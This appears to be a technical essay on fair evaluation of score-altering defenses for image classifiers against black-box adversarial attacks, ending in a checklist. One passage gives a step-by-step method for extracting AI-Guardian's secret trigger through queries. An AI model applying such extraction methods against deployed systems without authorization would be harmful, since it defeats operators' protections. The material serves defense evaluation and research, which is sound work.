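An attacker who knows about a defense can still run the ordinary attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well as the ordinary one under the same budgets. If it does worse, the adaptive attack is poor and the evaluator has learned little about the defense from it.

Javeri and colleagues' test of Gradient Confusion Defense fails this check. In their main results on the ImageNet vision transformer, unmodified Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of pictures. With the same query limit, their adaptive attacks succeeded less often, at 24.0% for averaging ten answers and 30.1% for Pendulum.

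Averaging couldn't have helped against Gradient Confusion Defense, which is deterministic and returns the same answer each time a query is repeated. Sending each query ten times under a limit of 1,000 left the attacker only 100 different proposals. The averaging attack also did worse than ordinary Square Attack against AAA, another deterministic defense, at 21.9% compared with 26.7%. Pendulum suits AAA because it exploits a regular pattern of rises and falls, which Gradient Confusion Defense doesn't have.

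A more relevant test would use knowledge of how this defense chooses its scores. An attacker could train a substitute model to estimate how the logits vary with the image, predict how the defense distorts the scores, and correct for the distortion. Because the published results include no attack of this kind, an operator can't use them to judge how the defense would perform against someone who had studied it.

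### May the defender assume that the attacker doesn't know?

Chen and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks are a limited threat in practice. They call the relationship between attackers and defenders double-blind, meaning that the attacker doesn't know the model or the defense. The attacker would need extra queries to discover the defense and considerable manual effort to design an attack against it. The defender could then change the curve, as Chen and colleagues did when they replaced the linear version with the sine.

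*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* takes the opposite view, based on Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography. The defender should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the system works, and may keep only a small secret comparable to an encryption key. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker should not be able to extract it by querying the system. The defense may use fresh random numbers for each query if their distribution is public. A fixed vector added to every output is not an acceptable secret, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

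By this standard, the parameters of Dashed Line Defense are poor secrets, because an attacker can estimate them from the jumps in the scores. The random factor in Random Logit Scaling is a legitimate secret, but an attacker can carry out the ratio attack without knowing it.

AI-Guardian, a defense from 2023, depends on a secret trigger, a fixed pattern that covers some of the pixels. Its designers trained a classifier to return labels in a scrambled order when the trigger is present. The deployed system adds the trigger to every picture and unscrambles the answer, so adversarial examples that an attacker crafts on the plain classifier are supposed to fail. The designers argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to obtain the trigger.

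Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, extracted all three parts of the secret without hacking anything. The attacker in this setting has full access to the plain classifier but can only query the defended system and read its logits. The attack on the version for MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, works as follows:

1. To find which pixels the trigger covers, query an all-black picture and then one picture for each pixel with only that pixel lit. If the logits don't change, the trigger covers the pixel. This takes 785 queries for a 28-by-28 picture.
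2. To find the scrambled order, measure on the plain classifier how easily a small perturbation turns each digit into each other digit. The easiest change for each digit reveals its scrambled label. This takes no queries.
3. To find the pattern itself, adjust a guess until the plain classifier with the guessed trigger gives the same answers as the defended system. The answers from step 1 are sufficient.

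Carlini recovered each part perfectly on 100 test models. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.25, the complete attack reduced the accuracy of the designers' own model to zero and made it give 92% of pictures a label the attacker chose. The designers, who had claimed 98% robustness, acknowledged that the attack works.

The attack on AI-Guardian shows that secret values stored only on the server can be extracted. It took fewer than 1,000 queries, while many experiments allow 10,000 for a single picture. But Carlini knew the design from the published paper and had to find only the secret values, so the case doesn't show that an outsider could identify an unknown defense from scratch. Unlike the defenses in the earlier examples, AI-Guardian also requires special training, and its attacker can inspect the plain classifier, which an attacker on a closed web service can't do.

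An attacker may not need a paper to identify the defense either. Ali and colleagues describe 2022 work by Sitawarin and colleagues, who used queries to reverse-engineer an unknown preprocessing step, such as resizing or cropping, and then adapted their attack to it. Some score-changing defenses would be even easier to recognize. If someone sends the same picture twice and every gap between logits changes by the same factor, the system is almost certainly scaling its logits at random.

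Chen and colleagues' point about manual effort is also weaker now. GPT-4 wrote all the code for the attack on AI-Guardian under Carlini's direction, and later models are much better at programming.

Results against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense are still useful because they indicate how a system would fare against someone who downloads Square Attack and runs it unchanged, and an operator may see many such attempts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls this kind of test the bare minimum and says there is no justification for making an unaware attacker the threat model. It also asks attackers to respect the limits that a defense states, so a label-only attack doesn't refute a claim about score-based attacks. The inversion and the ratio stay within those limits, since they use only the returned scores and need no larger perturbation budget, and Dashtbani and colleagues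 explicitly assume an attacker who knows how their defense works.

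## Comparing defenses fairly

A fair comparison changes only the defense. Every defense protects the same base model on the same images, and every attacker gets the same perturbation and query budgets. Each defense runs at settings that suit it and faces the attack most effective against it, and the results include its drawbacks for honest users. The 2026 comparisons by Fu et al., Javeri et al. and Dashtbani et al. each meet only some of these conditions.

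### One defense, six results

All three groups ran ordinary Square Attack on ImageNet against the sine version of AAA, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05. Fu and colleagues allowed 2,500 queries, Javeri and colleagues 1,000, and Dashtbani and colleagues 10,000.

| Base model | AAA interval | Query budget | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 6 | 2,500 | 47.6% |
| RegNet-Y | 6 | 2,500 | 38.3% |
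| MaxViT-T | 6 | 2,500 | 29.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 1,000 | 47.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 | 1,000 | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 10,000 | 57.2% |

The attack success rate varies by 30 points for what looks like the same defense. The base model explains part of this, since MaxViT-T resists Square Attack better than WideResNet-50 even without a defense. But the two ResNet-50 results also differ by ten points. The larger query budget probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because on CIFAR-10 a tenfold increase in queries raised the success rate against AAA-sine by only about two points.

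The interval length differs too. Fu and colleagues use 6 and call it the original default, while Dashtbani and colleagues use 4 and attribute it to AAA's official code. With the wave height set to 0.7, the reported margin moves the wrong way over a stretch of 2.6 logits at an interval of 6, but only 1.7 at an interval of 4. An attacker can jump the shorter stretch more easily, so beating AAA at 4 doesn't show that a defense would beat it at 6.

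Random Logit Scaling is just as sensitive to its settings. Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and measured a success rate of 69.3% for factors between 0.5 and 10, and 57.9% for factors between 0.1 and 10. Javeri and colleagues compare their Gradient Confusion Defense with Random Logit Scaling only for factors between 0.5 and 10. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeds on 30.7% of images against Gradient Confusion and 47.3% against Random Logit Scaling. When Dashtbani and colleagues tested with 1,000 queries, widening the range to include factors up to 1,000 lowered the success rate by about seven points. Gradient Confusion would probably still outperform Random Logit Scaling with the wider range, but by less.

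A fair comparison should also tune each defense equally. Dashtbani and colleagues tuned Randomized Feature Defense for each of their models but ran Boundary Defense at the same noise level on all of them. Square Attack succeeded against Boundary Defense on 95.5% of pictures with VGG-16, compared with 66.2% with ResNet-18. A different noise level might have helped on VGG-16.

### Does the attack work on the base model?

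Fu and colleagues ran four versions of Square Attack against every defense. The table gives the accuracy they measured, in percent, on 1,000 pictures that WideResNet-50 classifies correctly.

| Defense | Standard search | Accept worse proposals half the time | Simulated annealing | Reverse direction when stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 36.4 | 58.1 | 5.9 |
| Random noise, 0.01 | 46.4 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 55.5 |
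| Random noise, 0.02 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 55.7 |
| AAA, sine | 52.4 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 36.8 |
| AAA, linear | 73.4 | 70.8 | 61.9 | 22.2 |
| Dashed Line, random | 70.2 | 64.8 | 61.3 | 71.9 |
| Dashed Line, fixed | 72.3 | 64.8 | 60.9 | 71.9 |

Dashed Line Defense's worst case is 60.9% accuracy, under simulated annealing. Without a defense, the model keeps 58.1% accuracy under simulated annealing and 1.6% under standard Square Attack. The defense therefore adds 2.8 points against simulated annealing and 70.7 points against the standard attack. Its gains against simulated annealing are also small on the other two models, from 61.5% to 66.3% and from 78.0% to 81.4%. In a second experiment, with a Euclidean budget of 10 and 1,500 queries, MaxViT-T's accuracy under simulated annealing was 81.6% without the defense and 81.5% with it.

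The settings suggest why the attack is so weak. Simulated annealing always accepts a better proposal, and accepts one that is worse by $\Delta$ with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ falls as the search goes on. Fu and colleagues start at $T = 25$, multiply by 0.997 after each iteration, and return to 25 whenever 20 proposals in a row have failed. At the start, the attacker accepts a proposal that is worse by a full logit 96% of the time. After 500 iterations the figure is still 84%, and after 1,000 it is 45%. For much of the run the attacker is wandering almost at random. An attack that ignores the scores does equally well whatever a defense does to them, and the seven figures in the simulated annealing column do all lie between 55.9% and 61.9%.

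The 60.9% is still a valid upper limit. The attack fooled the defended model on 391 pictures, so a capable attacker can do at least that well. But the figure is poor evidence that a capable attacker would do no better, because the same attack also fails on 581 pictures when the model has no defense.

An attack built for one defense can be sound and still fail on the undefended model. Searching in the opposite direction fooled Chen and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 model on no images, yet it was their best attack on AAA's linear version. The evaluator then needs another control, such as an older version of the defense that the attack is known to beat. Simulated annealing fails both controls, but the reversal rule passes them, reducing accuracy to 5.9% on the undefended WideResNet-50 and to 22.2% on AAA-linear.

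Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found the same mistake in an older evaluation. The defense adjusts each picture to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts, which leaves the decision boundary almost unchanged. Its designers reported 86.0% accuracy under label-only attacks, both with and without the defense. Clean accuracy was 88.0%, so the attacks had barely worked. Croce and colleagues ran RayS with 10,000 queries and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defense, compared with the designers' headline figure of 79.2%.

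Software defaults can also weaken an attack. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial one. If an evaluator attacks a robust base model and tests the defended system on the results, most of the test images are therefore clean. For one defense, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy this way, and 52.2% when they used the altered images from failed attempts instead of the originals.

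### The "Nash equilibrium"

Fu and colleagues read their table as a game between attacker and defender, and call the worst case of Dashed Line Defense the "global Nash equilibrium", meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. On WideResNet-50 this doesn't quite hold, because a defender facing simulated annealing would gain a point by switching to AAA-linear (61.9%). The attacker would then switch to reversal and cut accuracy to 22.2%. The one-point difference could be chance, so it matters less than the small number of moves available to the attacker.

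No attack in the table sends the same query twice, so the noise defense isn't tested against averaging repeated answers, the obvious way to attack random noise. The random version of Dashed Line Defense scores 61.3%, slightly above the fixed one, but Fu and colleagues explain in an appendix that a few repeated queries per picture would defeat it. By that reasoning, the lowest figure in its row can't be the worst case.

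Adding a column for RayS would change the game more, because RayS would get practically the same results against the undefended model, AAA and Dashed Line Defense. The inversion described earlier would add another column. The equilibrium applies only to the four search rules included in the game. Against those four, Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case result on all three models, under both norms.

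### Each defense against its own worst attack

Javeri and colleagues report the success rate of the stronger of their two adaptive attacks in a column headed "Max". For Gradient Confusion Defense on the ImageNet vision transformer, that attack is Pendulum, at 30.1%, although the ordinary Square Attack had reached 33.8%.

The maximum has to include the ordinary attack, because the attacker can always use it. Gradient Confusion Defense, at 33.8%, does better than AAA, at 40.5%, but is only 2.4 points better than Random Logit Scaling, at 36.2% under the averaging attack. On 1,000 pictures, a gap that small could easily be chance. Without adaptive attacks, AAA would look better than Gradient Confusion Defense, at 26.7% against 33.8%.

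The paper doesn't specify whether repeated queries count towards the limit of 1,000, but the results suggest that they do. The averaging attack reached only 24.0% against a deterministic defense. Averaging can't change such a defense's answers, so if repeats didn't count, the attack should have matched the ordinary attack at about 34%, apart from random variation in the search.

Dashtbani and colleagues are more open about this in their main test, where averaging ten answers uses 10,000 queries. Their appendix, however, equates 10,000 queries at 100 repeats with 500 iterations. Dividing 10,000 by 100 gives only 100 iterations, so readers can't be sure what limit applied to the heaviest averaging.

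Their tables do contain enough attacks to find a worst case for each defense. These figures are for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05:

| Defense | Ordinary Square Attack | Highest success rate reported | Attack that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine, interval 4 | 45.8% | 81.4% | Square Attack with reversal |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 79.4% | NES |
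| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 75.7% | Square Attack, 25 answers averaged |
| Randomized Feature Defense | 70.9% | 86.6% | Square Attack, 50 answers averaged |
| Boundary Defense, noise of 1.0 | 66.2% | 88.9% | Square Attack, 50 answers averaged |
| Random Noise Defense, 0.02 | 79.0% | 94.9% | Square Attack, 25 answers averaged |
| Random Noise Defense, 0.01 | 89.8% | 97.0% | Square Attack, 25 answers averaged |

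The defenses' results span 47 points under ordinary Square Attack but only 21 in the worst cases, where every defense fails on at least three quarters of the pictures. Dashtbani and colleagues write that Random Logit Scaling beats AAA even without an adaptive attack on AAA. This is true of the wider range under Square Attack and SignHunter, another score-based attack. In the worst cases, the two defenses are two to six points apart.

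The NES result is surprising because nobody adapted the attack to the defense. NES estimates the gradient from many small random changes, 30 per step in this test, so it already averages out some of the randomness in the scores. On the undefended model, it needs 347 queries per success, compared with 115 for Square Attack. Fu and colleagues used only Square Attack because a benchmark ranks it as the strongest score-based attack and two alternatives did poorly in their first tests. The ResNet-18 results show that the best attack on a base model need not be the best one against a defense.

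### The base model as the first rival

A defense that acts at prediction time should at least beat the same model without it. Croce and colleagues applied this test to nine defenses that run an optimization for each query, either to clean up the image or to adapt the model. They gave the attacker full access, which is a harsher setting than a query attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, except for the activation defense, which was tested at 2/255.

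| What the defense does | Originally reported | Re-tested | Base model alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Moves the picture to raise the loss summed over all labels | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Cleans the picture with an attack detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores natural image structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
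| Raises confidence in the predicted label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Corrects the network's hidden activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Cleans the picture with a self-supervised task | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Cleans the picture with a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Four of the nine defenses scored below their own base model. Some of those losses are only one or two points and could be chance, but the gains that the designers reported disappeared. Where the base model was weak, the defenses added a little, except for the generative model, which added 33.7 points. It still scored well below the adversarially trained base models in the table, and it took 176 times the computation of a plain classifier. The self-supervised defense is slower still because it runs five optimization steps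 at each of eleven strengths and keeps the best result.

The confidence-raising defense's 66.6% comes entirely from the adversarially trained base model. Without the base model's column, a reader would probably credit all of it to the defense.

Later work is mixed. The estimates for DiffPure that Yuezhang and Wei collected in 2025 fell from 70.64% to 16.8% as the evaluations improved. The 2026 papers on score-changing defenses report large gains over their base models under ordinary attacks. On the vision transformer, for example, Gradient Confusion Defense cut the success rate of Square Attack from 97.9% to 33.8%. But Javeri and colleagues omit the undefended model from their table of adaptive attacks, and Dashtbani and colleagues omit it from their averaging tests. Readers can see the weakness of simulated annealing only because Fu and colleagues include the undefended model throughout.

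### Matching clean accuracy

If one defense scores 71% under attack with a clean accuracy of 82%, and another scores 59% with a clean accuracy of 94%, neither is better on both measures. Most defenses have a setting that trades one figure for the other, so an evaluator should run each defense at several settings and plot accuracy under attack against clean accuracy. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The settings of a defense that no other setting dominates form its accuracy-robustness curve, or Pareto frontier. The evaluator can then compare two defenses by reading both curves at the same clean accuracy.

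Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, use such curves to test a simple way of sparing honest users. Their system classifies each picture normally and applies a defense only if the top probability is below a threshold $t$:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} f_D(x) & \text{if } \max_i p_i(x) < t \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_D$ is the defended model. Two labels tie for first place on the decision boundary, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. If $t$ is above 0.5, an attack that follows the boundary therefore has to pass through the region where the defense is active. Most clean images have confidence above $t$, so the defense is not active on them.

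These results are for a CIFAR-10 model with input noise of 0.05. The attack is PopSkipJump, a label-only method designed for classifiers with noisy outputs, run with a Euclidean budget of 3 and 20,000 queries.

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (defense always on) | 82% | 71% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% |

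Lowering the threshold to 0.8 raises clean accuracy by 12 points, to 94%, and lowers accuracy under attack by 12 points, to 59%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how other defenses with 94% clean accuracy perform under attack. Always-on noise of 0.02 has the same clean accuracy and scores 53% under attack, six points lower. The best thresholded setting at that clean accuracy scores 62%, nine points higher than always-on noise.

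The gain is less certain than it looks on the curve. Zimmer and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on only 100 pictures, which gives each figure a standard error of about five points. Their main table lists 21 thresholded noise settings with a clean accuracy of at least 94%, and these average 52% under attack. If all 21 were equally good, the best would still score about 61% by luck. If all the settings were tested on the same 100 pictures, they share some of this error, and less of the gain is due to luck. A curve made of the best settings favors whichever method had more settings to choose from. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the settings on one set of pictures and measuring their accuracy on another.

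Zimmer and colleagues also include an adversarially trained model. At a clean accuracy of 91%, it keeps 83% under PopSkipJump, while the best thresholded defense keeps 49%. Under SurFree, a label-only attack that assumes consistent answers, the adversarially trained model keeps 76% and the best thresholded defense keeps 84%. No single thresholded defense achieved both 49% and 84%, since the first figure comes from random changes to the picture and the second from JPEG compression.

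Adversarial training aims to raise the model's tolerance, while label-preserving defenses leave it unchanged. Any table that includes both should have a note explaining this difference. It also needs a column for full-access attacks, run on the base model so that distorted scores can't interfere with the attack.

### What altered scores have to beat

Clean accuracy can't distinguish two defenses that keep every label, because both have the same clean accuracy as the base model. Plotted against clean accuracy, their curves would fall on a single vertical line. These defenses give up score quality for protection, so the plot should use score distance instead.

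Each of these defenses has a setting that controls the distortion. Fu and colleagues find that a larger interval strengthens Dashed Line Defense and allows larger changes to the scores. A wider range of factors does the same for Random Logit Scaling. A designer can therefore win a comparison by distorting more. On the ImageNet pictures that Javeri and colleagues measured, Gradient Confusion Defense changes the probabilities by an average total of 0.58, and Random Logit Scaling by 0.33. Gradient Confusion also adds about 15% to inference time, which is a lot for a lead of 2.4 points on the vision transformer. To find out which defense is better, somebody would have to run both at settings that change the probabilities by the same amount.

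The end point of this scale is to return only the predicted label, without scores. This keeps every label unchanged, requires no extra computation and leaves a score-based attack with no scores to use. None of the three papers from 2026 tests this defense, but every comparison should include it.

Altered scores can't beat this baseline against a capable attacker, who can always ignore them. Their one possible advantage is against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. Misleading scores may lead that attacker to persist with a failing score-based attack, whereas receiving only a label would prompt a switch to a label-only attack such as RayS. A paper that relies on this decoy effect should say so and measure it.

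The other possible justification is that honest users need scores. This holds only if the altered scores are more useful to them than a label alone, which score distance can roughly check. A user who sees only a label could treat it as 100% certain. If the true top probability is $p$, this changes the probabilities by $2(1-p)$ in total, or 0.4 for the invented cat picture with $p = 0.80$. Gradient Confusion Defense changes them by 0.58 on average, which corresponds to $p = 0.71$. If a model's average confidence is above 0.71, the scores from that defense are on average further from the true probabilities than if the user had treated every label as 100% certain.

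A second baseline is to return truthful but coarse scores. How coarse they need to be depends on the picture. In the earlier ratio attack example, the probability for "cat" was 0.69 with the stripes alone, 0.73 with the harmful square and 0.58 with the useful one. Rounding every probability to one decimal place gives margins of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so the attacker still ranks all three correctly.

The service could hide more by returning only the label and whether the top probability reaches 0.9, the threshold below which the clinic from the third section sends a scan to a doctor. All three altered pictures and the clean one would get the answer "no", so the attacker would learn nothing from it. The clinic's rule would work on every scan, which it doesn't under Random Logit Scaling. An attacker could still search for where the answer changes, as label-only attacks do with the decision boundary,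 so an evaluator would have to attack this baseline too.

### Checklist

1. Say whether the claim is about the model's tolerance or about accuracy under particular attacks.
2. Name the base model and its weights, and use the same pictures for every defense. State whether they include pictures the model gets wrong.
3. State the norm, the perturbation budget and the query budget. Count every repeated query.
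4. Publish the settings of every defense. Tune all of them with equal effort, on pictures that are not in the final test.
5. Include the undefended base model in every table, including the tables of adaptive attacks.
6. Show that each attack works on the base model. If it targets one defense, show that it beats a weaker version of that defense.
7. Run Square Attack, a gradient-estimating attack and a current label-only attack against every defense.
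8. Add an attack designed for each defense: averaging for random answers, and reversal or inversion for a fixed curve.
9. Count a picture as broken if any attack broke it, the ordinary ones included.
10. Report clean accuracy and label agreement, on attacked pictures as well as clean ones.
11. Report calibration error, score distance and how many pictures cross the thresholds that users act on.
12. Compare defenses at equal clean accuracy. If they all keep the label, compare them at equal score distance.
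13. Report the added running time and the access to the model that each defense needs.
14. Include a service that returns only the label, and one that returns coarse but truthful scores.
15. If adversarial training is in the table, state its aim and add a column for attacks with full access.
16. Give the sample size and an interval for every rate, and repeat random attacks with new seeds.
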